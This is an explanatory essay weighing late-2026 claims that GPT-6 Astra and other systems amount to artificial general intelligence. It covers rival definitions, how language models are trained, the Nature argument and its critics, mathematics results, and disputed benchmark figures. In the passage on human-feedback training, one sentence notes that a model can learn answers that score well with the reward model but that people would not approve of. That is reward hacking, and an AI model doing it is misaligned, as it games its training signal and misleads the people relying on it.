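# Whether current AI progress justifies claims of artificial general intelligence

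## What "artificial general intelligence" means and how today's systems learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with the general abilities of a human, unlike a program that can only play chess or filter spam. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's reply that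 Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The missing definition matters because, as Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* points out, the field reached AGI years ago by some older meanings of the term, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### Three definitions

Computer scientists took up the term "artificial general intelligence" around 2000, partly to protest the field's focus on single tasks. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and some researchers thought their colleagues were neglecting their original goal of building a broadly capable machine. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute tells this history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues,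 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition included learning to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was created.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Matching people or excelling at only a handful of jobs is not enough, and how the system acquired its skill does not matter. An advantage of this definition is that wages and prices offer a way to measure performance. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, list several drawbacks, including that some abilities people associate with intelligence have no clear market value and that a system able to do a job may never do it, for legal or ethical reasons. The charter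 also does not specify which humans the system has to outperform. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or some average. OpenAI has also used a different wording in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work.

ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes a series of puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, and to do so as efficiently. The reasoning goes back to a 2019 argument by François Chollet. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that a high test score shows skill, but a developer can produce skill with enough training data, so the score alone does not prove that a system can reason about anything new. ARC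 Prize's definition does not specify whether a measure of efficiency should include earlier training. A model that masters a strange game in fewer moves than a person looks efficient if one counts only from the first move, but much less so if one includes the text it was trained on. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, takes the longer view in Musser's article and says that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet.

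Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while an early chatbot was mediocre at a broad range. Morris and colleagues chose the examples below in 2023, so the right-hand column is not a guide to current models.

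| Level | Performance on most tasks in scope | Narrow example | General example, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
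| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so a few brilliant results do not raise it. The language models of 2023 could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were worse at mathematics and factual accuracy, so their overall rating was Emerging. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality, but they make physical tasks optional and rate autonomy on a separate scale. They think Competent AGI best fits most older definitions, and they place OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at Exceptional.

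The grid also has gaps. It classes systems only as narrow or general, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised in 2025, proposing five steps instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The paper that proposes the grid names no set of tasks and does not say how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one, as Scientific American observed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the grid for lacking a settled procedure for revising its levels or choice of tests, which leaves much to the discretion of a laboratory that builds these systems.

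Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, partly filled the gap in March 2026. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and propose testing each by giving AI systems and people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. The result would be a profile showing what share of the human sample the system beats on each faculty. Their sample represents all adults with at least a secondary education, whereas the 2023 grid compares a system with people who are skilled at the task. A model could easily beat the median adult in Burnell's sample at drafting a contract and lose to the median lawyer. Hendrycks and colleagues, in a 2025 definition, chose a third standard, the well-educated adult. The proposal is also mostly a plan so far, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are scarce for learning, attention,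 metacognition and social cognition.

A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a company trains software on one occupation after another until it does most paid work better than people do, but the software needs a million new examples to learn an occupation that did not exist last year. This system meets OpenAI's charter definition but not ARC Prize's, because a person could learn the new job in a few weeks. Morris and colleagues would probably not call it general either. Now suppose another system learns any skill as fast as a person but never gets better than the median practitioner. It meets ARC Prize's definition and counts as Competent AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition. It does not meet OpenAI's, because about half of the practitioners in any trade still outperform it.

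People have disagreed about real systems in the same way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because of their breadth, while Morris and colleagues gave the same models their lowest rating for general systems. Three years later, Brockman was ready to call Astra AGI, but ARC Prize was not, even though Astra had nearly completed the organization's newest test.

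### A measure without humans in it

All three definitions use people as the ruler. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do without. Their starting point was an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

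π stands for the agent, which is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. μ stands for an environment, such as a game, a maze or a stock market, that produces those observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string needs a program about as long as the string itself. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

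The term 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the weight of each environment, and every extra bit of description halves it. An environment that needs 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.5 in the other adds 0.1 to its score from the first and about 0.0005 from the second. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting partly because there are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would not have a finite sum. They also wanted to favour agents that prefer simple explanations, as intelligence tests for people tacitly do. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, and tests don't give credit for 58, even though a polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

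This measure puts the researchers' complaint of 2000 into mathematical form, and Deep Blue scores very badly on it. Deep Blue would collect a high reward in the chess environment, but chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A simple program that records which actions have brought reward and mostly repeats them would score higher, because it gets a little reward in almost every environment.

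Nobody can compute Υ, however, because nobody can compute K. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output would require running every shorter program and checking that none of them produces it. Some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can tell which ones will, a result known as the halting problem. A shorter program that is still running might still produce the output. Finding a short program therefore sets an upper limit on K, but the true value may be lower. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as a major limitation, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concludes that the measure cannot evaluate real agents directly. The choice of programming language for measuring length can also change which of two agents ranks higher.

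Legg and Hutter knew all this and replied that they had written a definition, not a test. A practical test would have to sample a finite number of environments. Even so, the formula would not settle the argument over Astra, because it does not specify a human-level score. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score, but suspected the result might not be very high, because so much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses.

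### Learning from reward

The V in the formula comes from reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for laying its foundations, and NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* describes the field as learning how to act from evaluative feedback. Evaluative feedback is a score for what the learner did, without any indication of what it should have done.

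Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide, used here with rounder numbers. The *state* is where the agent is, at the bottom of the slide or at the top. At the bottom, it has two possible *actions*, to rest or to climb. At the top, it slides down whatever it does. The *reward* is a number that follows each action: 1 for resting, 0 for climbing, and 4 for sliding. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. "Always rest" is one policy, and "climb whenever at the bottom" is another.

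To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole run of rewards. The usual choice is the discounted return,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward is worth now. With γ at 0.9, three steps of resting give 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.71. Three steps of the climbing policy (climb, slide, climb again) give 0 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 0 = 3.6. Climbing wins. With γ at 0.2 the returns are 1.24 for resting and 0.8 for climbing, and the better policy is to stay on the ground. The slide is the same in both cases. Only the weight on the future has changed.

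The agent doesn't know these numbers at the start and has to learn them. One of Legg and Hutter's simple learners picks the action with the best record nine times out of ten and a random action the tenth time. The random actions matter because an agent that never tries climbing never learns about the slide. But this learner judges each action only by the next reward, so it rates climbing as worthless even after it has slid down a few times. It needs a way to credit the climb for a reward that arrives one step later, and much of the technical work in RL is about assigning that credit when the delay is hundreds or thousands of steps.

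### From raw text to a released model

A language model such as Astra is a neural network, in effect a formula with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Companies train a model by adjusting its weights in stages, and most of the argument over AGI is about what a model can learn at each stage.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training program then compares this prediction with the token that follows. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, so it falls from 1.39 to 0.69 as that probability rises from 25% to 50%. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then moves on to the next piece of text. Pretraining involves no reward, and the model takes no actions in the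 sense of the slide example. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that models learn more from this task than it might appear, because good prediction requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video across all stages of training. Much of this data comes from the public web. Some comes from earlier OpenAI models, which generated examples where suitable data was scarce, and some from experienced professionals hired to produce samples of real office work. "Human-made text" is therefore still a fair description of most such training data, but not all of it.

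A pretrained model continues text. It does not reliably answer questions, since a question on a web page is as likely to be followed by another question as by an answer. Developers use human feedback to correct this. In the standard version, people choose the better of two answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in line with those choices. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. The language model is then trained by reinforcement learning, with that score as its reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. NSF credits this technique with teaching ChatGPT and other leading chatbots to answer helpfully and accurately. However, the reward only predicts what people would approve of, so a model can learn to give answers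 that score well but that people would not approve of. Supervision can also come from other models. Fried reported that, according to OpenAI, Astra was the company's first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising training.

A program can grade some tasks without human judgment, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running code against a set of tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at such a task, the program marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model can practise this way on a huge scale and may find methods that appear in no human text. The technique works only for tasks with answers that a program can check, which include proofs in a formal language but not sensible plans for a failing school.

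The training stages are less neatly ordered in practice than in outline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning (RL) and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) but doesn't detail the training procedure. OpenAI's safety overview describes alignment work from the choice of pre-training data through to grading during RL.

After the company releases the model, the weights normally stop changing, and every user's requests run through the same weights. The newest data in Astra's training dates from 6 August 2026, four weeks before the launch, so that version's weights contain nothing about later events. OpenAI may train on people's exchanges with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings, but those exchanges can change a model's weights only through another round of training at the company.

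### Weights and context

A released model can still do new things without any change to its weights, because its behaviour also depends on its context: the instructions, documents, conversation and notes available to it while it works. For example, a model can play a newly invented board game when the rules are in its context, but it loses that ability when they are removed.

A model can take in only a limited amount at once, called its context window. The software around the model, called its harness, determines what happens when the window fills up. Harnesses have commonly had the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, which can lose details such as why an earlier repair failed. In Codex, OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out, which from the outside looks much like remembering.

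It also makes it harder to say what one is testing. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people use and because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that this has an awkward consequence: a model becomes more intelligent when somebody improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The effect can be large. On ARC Prize's newest test, Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. This hardly matters under OpenAI's charter definition, since the work gets done whether the model or the harness is responsible, but it matters a lot under ARC Prize's, because somebody has to decide whether a system that has written itself good notes has acquired a skill.

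## The case that general intelligence has arrived

At a press briefing on the day of Astra's release, Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," TechRepublic reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and said "it might be about this model", according to Information Age. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, writes that he had once expected a single big moment but now thought AGI had come in bits and pieces. He was less definite about the date before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the previous model, Astra or the next one might cross most people's threshold, and called AGI "this blurry thing".

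Like Huang, Brockman did not define AGI at the launch, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so reporters used different definitions. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presented the claim alongside the charter's definition, which is about economically valuable work. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used the looser definition of systems that are generally smarter than humans.

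Brockman had come closer to a definition of his own in April, when he rated himself "70 to 80% there". *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him as expecting an AGI that would still be "jagged", meaning brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, but would at least be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. That helps explain his emphasis in September on Astra's main new ability, which is to operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does. Earlier models mostly depended on connectors written for each program, and Brockman told Stratechery that computer use was "almost this universal connector". A model that can open any program can at least attempt all of those tasks. Brockman's standard is lower than the charter's, because it covers only work on a computer and does not require the AI to outperform anyone.

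He also responded to the objection that a real AGI would keep learning after training. He told Stratechery that what matters is whether the system adapts to its user's needs, not whether it stores memories in its weights or in a file of notes.

Such a loose claim would have been awkward in February. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft then still called for an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would have ended once the panel had verified one, according to Willison's (2026) history of the clause. The companies announced new terms in April, and Stratechery's interviewer understood that AGI was no longer part of them. Before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or close, but that the term was "irrelevant" marketing and declaring AGI would have no significance, Information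 Age reports. He still expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things in a way that matters, and called that "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios (2026).

### Huang's two claims

Huang had already announced AGI in March 2026, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be before an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth billions of dollars. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He added that Fridman had said a billion but "didn't say forever". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he describes an AI agent creating a digital influencer or a social app that becomes an instant success. Many people use it for a couple of months, and then it "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

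This is a modest standard, because one success among many attempts is enough to meet it. Suppose each of 100,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of building a billion-dollar business. About ten will succeed, and somebody can truthfully say that an AI has done it, but an agent picked at random will almost certainly fail. Most people who ask whether a system has human-level abilities want to know what an agent picked at random can do.

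Huang's view of intelligence is also more limited than the word AGI suggests. He told Fridman that intelligence is "a functional thing", a loop of perceiving, understanding, reasoning and planning, and that it is much less than humanity. As an example, he said that computers became superhuman at reading scans around 2020, yet the number of radiologists grew, because reading scans is one task in a job whose purpose is to diagnose disease. On this account, AI can beat people at the central task of an occupation without being able to take over the whole job. AGI could therefore have arrived in Huang's sense but not in the sense of OpenAI's charter.

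In his much shorter post of 6 September, Huang said that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's systems, counted four years "from ChatGPT to o1 to Astra", declared that AGI had arrived, congratulated OpenAI and said that 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips were on the way. Kanchwala reproduces the post in full in *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, so the two claims are consistent only if he raised the standard in between, and he didn't say whether he had.

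### The argument in *Nature*

A proper argument for the claim had appeared in *Nature* early in 2026, months before Astra. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science, wrote it after discussing the question for a year at the University of California San Diego. Johnson summarises it for the university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* collects philosophers' reactions. The argument runs roughly as follows.

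1. General intelligence consists of breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. Individual humans have it.
2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every domain, a body, human-like workings or better-than-human ability.
3. We infer it in other people from what they say and do and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. Fairness requires the same standard for machines.
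4. The leading language models perform with this breadth and depth.
5. So the leading language models have general intelligence.

The first premise sets no exact threshold, because Chen and his co-authors think any threshold would be arbitrary. They think there are still clear cases on both sides, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. They set aside the view that not even humans have it. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher, called this the important step at Daily Nous. It is more contestable than it looks, because Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score very high on a universal measure of intelligence.

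The second premise rests on the limits we accept in human intelligence. No expert knows a whole field, and nobody thinks humans lack general intelligence because they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. Chen argues that people confuse general intelligence with superintelligence and so demand from a machine what no individual person can do.

For the fourth premise, the essay sorts the evidence into tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. Other researchers at San Diego had found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his co-authors think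 the models had reached the first two tiers and that the third is more than we ask of people. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (An LLM is a large language model.)

If they are right, AGI arrived before Astra, and Brockman's date is too late. Their conclusion is also weaker than OpenAI's definition requires. They treat speed, efficiency and profit as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of it, so a model could satisfy all their premises and still be worse than people at most paid work.

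### Objections and replies

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods with complete confidence. Chen and his co-authors reply that humans also have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert them confidently. Critics at Daily Nous answered that the mistakes are of a different kind. One said that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge is thin, and expected her actual errors to fall there, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. The second premise rules out demanding perfection, but it still allows us to demand some idea of where one's mistakes are likely to be, which most competent adults have.

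The essay argues that an intelligent being doesn't need a body to act through. It cites Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary alien who communicates by radio, both of whom we would call intelligent. Daniel Story objects that the essay starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body. By this definition, the alien may be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. Story is right about the wording, but the problem is easy to fix by leaving physical tasks out of the definition, as Morris and colleagues do, which makes the claim slightly weaker.

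The objection about autonomy is harder to answer. Models do not set their own goals, and even coding agents typically start work when a user gives them a task. The essay compares models to the Oracle of Delphi, which we could call intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner objected that this comparison assumes what it is meant to show. Some experts hold that general intelligence includes forming new goals in a new situation and pursuing them flexibly, and an oracle does neither.

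Children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess player who needed ten years to master the game is as good as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess, but if both players took up Go, most people would expect the faster learner to do better. The reply therefore does not work under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

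Other critics doubt that the models understand anything. Some call them "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Others say the models lack a model of the world. The essay responds to the second objection by arguing that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that definition, a system that can say where a ball would have rolled on a steeper slope has a world model, however it works internally.

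Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to the third premise because he thinks a system's internal workings matter. A look-up table that listed a good reply to every possible input would pass any test given through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin says that when we credit a person with intelligence, we rely on both their behaviour and our knowledge that a human brain produced it. He compares this to judging whether something in a grocery store grew naturally. A quick look is normally enough, but not for a shopper who knows that many people have been making convincing imitations.

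The table is a thought experiment, and language models are not look-up tables. But Maudlin's more general point, that the same performance can be weaker evidence in a machine than in a person, matters in practice. Human abilities tend to occur together. Anyone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also read a calendar and follow simple instructions, so an examiner doesn't need to check. Brockman acknowledged in April that models, by contrast, were superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones. An examiner who wants to infer breadth from behaviour therefore has to test a model on easy things that nobody would bother to test in a person. The third premise can still be true, but the fourth needs much more evidence than a list of expert achievements.

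### The evidence from mathematics

The expert achievements have meanwhile become much more impressive. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems whose most difficult part is Tier 4. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, according to QbitAI's September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had revised the problems in between, but the revisions are unlikely to explain a gain of more than 90 percentage points.

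OpenAI's launch figures also show that other models performed close to Astra's level. Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, scored 87.8% on the same tier, and OpenAI's previous model scored 83.0%. Fable 5.1 also beat Astra on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, where it scored 65.0% to Astra's 57.2%. If scores like these establish general intelligence, they establish it for several models, so singling out Astra requires some other reason.

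Solving an open problem is better evidence against the charge of parroting than solving a benchmark problem, because there is no known answer for the model to have memorised. OpenAI published two such results with Astra, both about prime numbers. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The twin prime conjecture, that the bound can be lowered to 2, is still far from proved. The other result concerns unusually large gaps between primes, where Astra improved a term in a bound that had stood unchanged for more than 80 years.

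The more famous results came from other systems or from later in the year. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate the best answer when finding it exactly would take too long. Scott Aaronson reports in his post *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only rearrange what they have read. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI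 each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. GeekRadar reported that in December another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

These proofs put AI, taken as a whole, at or near the essay's highest tier. They are weaker evidence for the claim about Astra. The prime-gap results are part of Astra's record, but the Navier–Stokes and Poincaré results came from models that the public could not use. Generality is a property of a single system, so combining an internal model's proof with Astra's skill with spreadsheets does not show that either system is general.

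On 11 September, before the autumn proofs, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but they objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They thought this was harming mathematics, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the goal of understanding.

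The proxy usually works when the author is human. Someone who has spent years on a theorem can explain why it is true and guess where else the method might help, so colleagues learn more than the result. A proof that a computer has checked line by line guarantees that the theorem is true, but it may teach its readers very little. That is a problem for the medallists, who mainly want to understand the proof, but engineers can sometimes accept it. Brockman told Stratechery that, a month before a deadline for OpenAI's own chip, the team let a model keep optimising the design without stopping to work out what it had changed, because they could verify that the result was correct. They read the changes afterwards.

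Their declaration does not deny that AGI has arrived, and Chen and his co-authors could reply that nobody looks inside a mathematician's head to verify understanding either. A proof by itself tests only one part of what a mathematician does. Understanding also shows in other behaviour, such as explaining an idea clearly, spotting why a plausible argument fails, and choosing a question worth years of work, and people can test models on all of these.

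## The case that the claim has not been established

Critics of the claim make three objections. Some say Astra's record is incomplete, which more testing could fix. Others say even a full set of high scores would not amount to generality, and a few of them think no machine could ever have it. Still others say that the label AGI is not useful, whether or not a system qualifies for it. Someone can hold one of these views and reject the other two, so answering one objection may not answer the others.

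### Gaps in the evidence

AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, responded to Huang and Brockman within a week. It compared Astra with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since 1950, and noted that none of them is generally accepted. Astra has results on only some of these tests. It did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, but ARC Prize, which runs that test, declined to call it AGI. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath, 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The last two scores don't appear to meet Brockman's standard of almost any intellectual task on a computer, though it is hard to be sure without knowing how people would do on the same tasks.

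For two of the oldest proposed tests, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. One is Turing's Imitation Game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The other is the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by originating something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Other tests on the list are harder to run. In the "coffee test", which Scientific American describes, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, it has to pass any test that examiners can construct from the objects in a room, without its builders knowing the test in advance.

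These gaps in testing do not show that Astra lacks the untested abilities. But its abilities are so uneven that nobody can safely infer the untested ones from its existing scores. One easily tested prediction comes from Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, who told Information Age he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

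In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to decide in advance what would count as enough evidence. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and agreed that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Brundage staked $20,000 for charity on yes, and Marcus staked $2,000 on no.

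| Who could be expected to do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write newspaper-quality biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
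| The most proficient humans | With little or no human help, write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The rules are fairly generous in other respects. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, though ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges are supposed to decide whether a task could be done with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried it.

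The threshold is very demanding. A system that did everything in the first two rows would score six and fail. To reach eight, it would also have to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, and few humans have done any of these. A win for Brundage would therefore be strong evidence that AI has become general, but a win for Marcus would be only weak evidence that it has not.

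On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that as far as he knew no AI had done any of the ten tasks. This is hard to maintain for the task of converting proofs, because a month earlier OpenAI had published solutions by an internal version of Astra to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten solutions came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that no step was missing. Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof followed a few days after Marcus's post.

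None of this exactly meets the terms of the bet, which were later clarified to require a perfect score on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. As Willison points out, OpenAI also didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. But the judges have to rule on feasibility, and by that standard Astra has probably done the task or come close. They might also accept the Navier–Stokes proof as a Nobel-calibre discovery, although the bet requires one that shifts a paradigm. Even if they accepted both, Brundage would need six more tasks.

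### The scores that changed

OpenAI also changed some of its evidence after publishing it. Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered figures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% by late afternoon, and later back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score changed from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. Some of the other changes favoured Anthropic.

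Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was more charitable, saying that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, settings and grading are still changing. He suggested that companies should say what they changed. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points anyway.

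The changes do not affect the AGI question much. Astra stayed ahead of Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath throughout, and nobody's definition of AGI depends on the difference between 2% and 4.2%. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't tell what the hallucination rate means. Reuel and Hardy found that OpenAI's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, doesn't even give the number of questions. On a test with 200 questions, the two rates would be four mistakes and about eight, a difference that could easily be chance, but on a test with 10,000 they would be 200 and 420, which is unlikely to be. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% on its own benchmark, down from 92% for the previous model. Both companies' figures can be right because the tests differ, but a reader who saw only one of them would be badly misled.

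Artificial Analysis also gave Astra 61 on its overall index, the same score as the model it replaced, which is one more reason not to single Astra out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some independent researchers say Astra's record scores depend on heavy optimisation of the prompts. If so, the people who wrote the prompts deserve some of the credit for those scores.

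### From scores to generality

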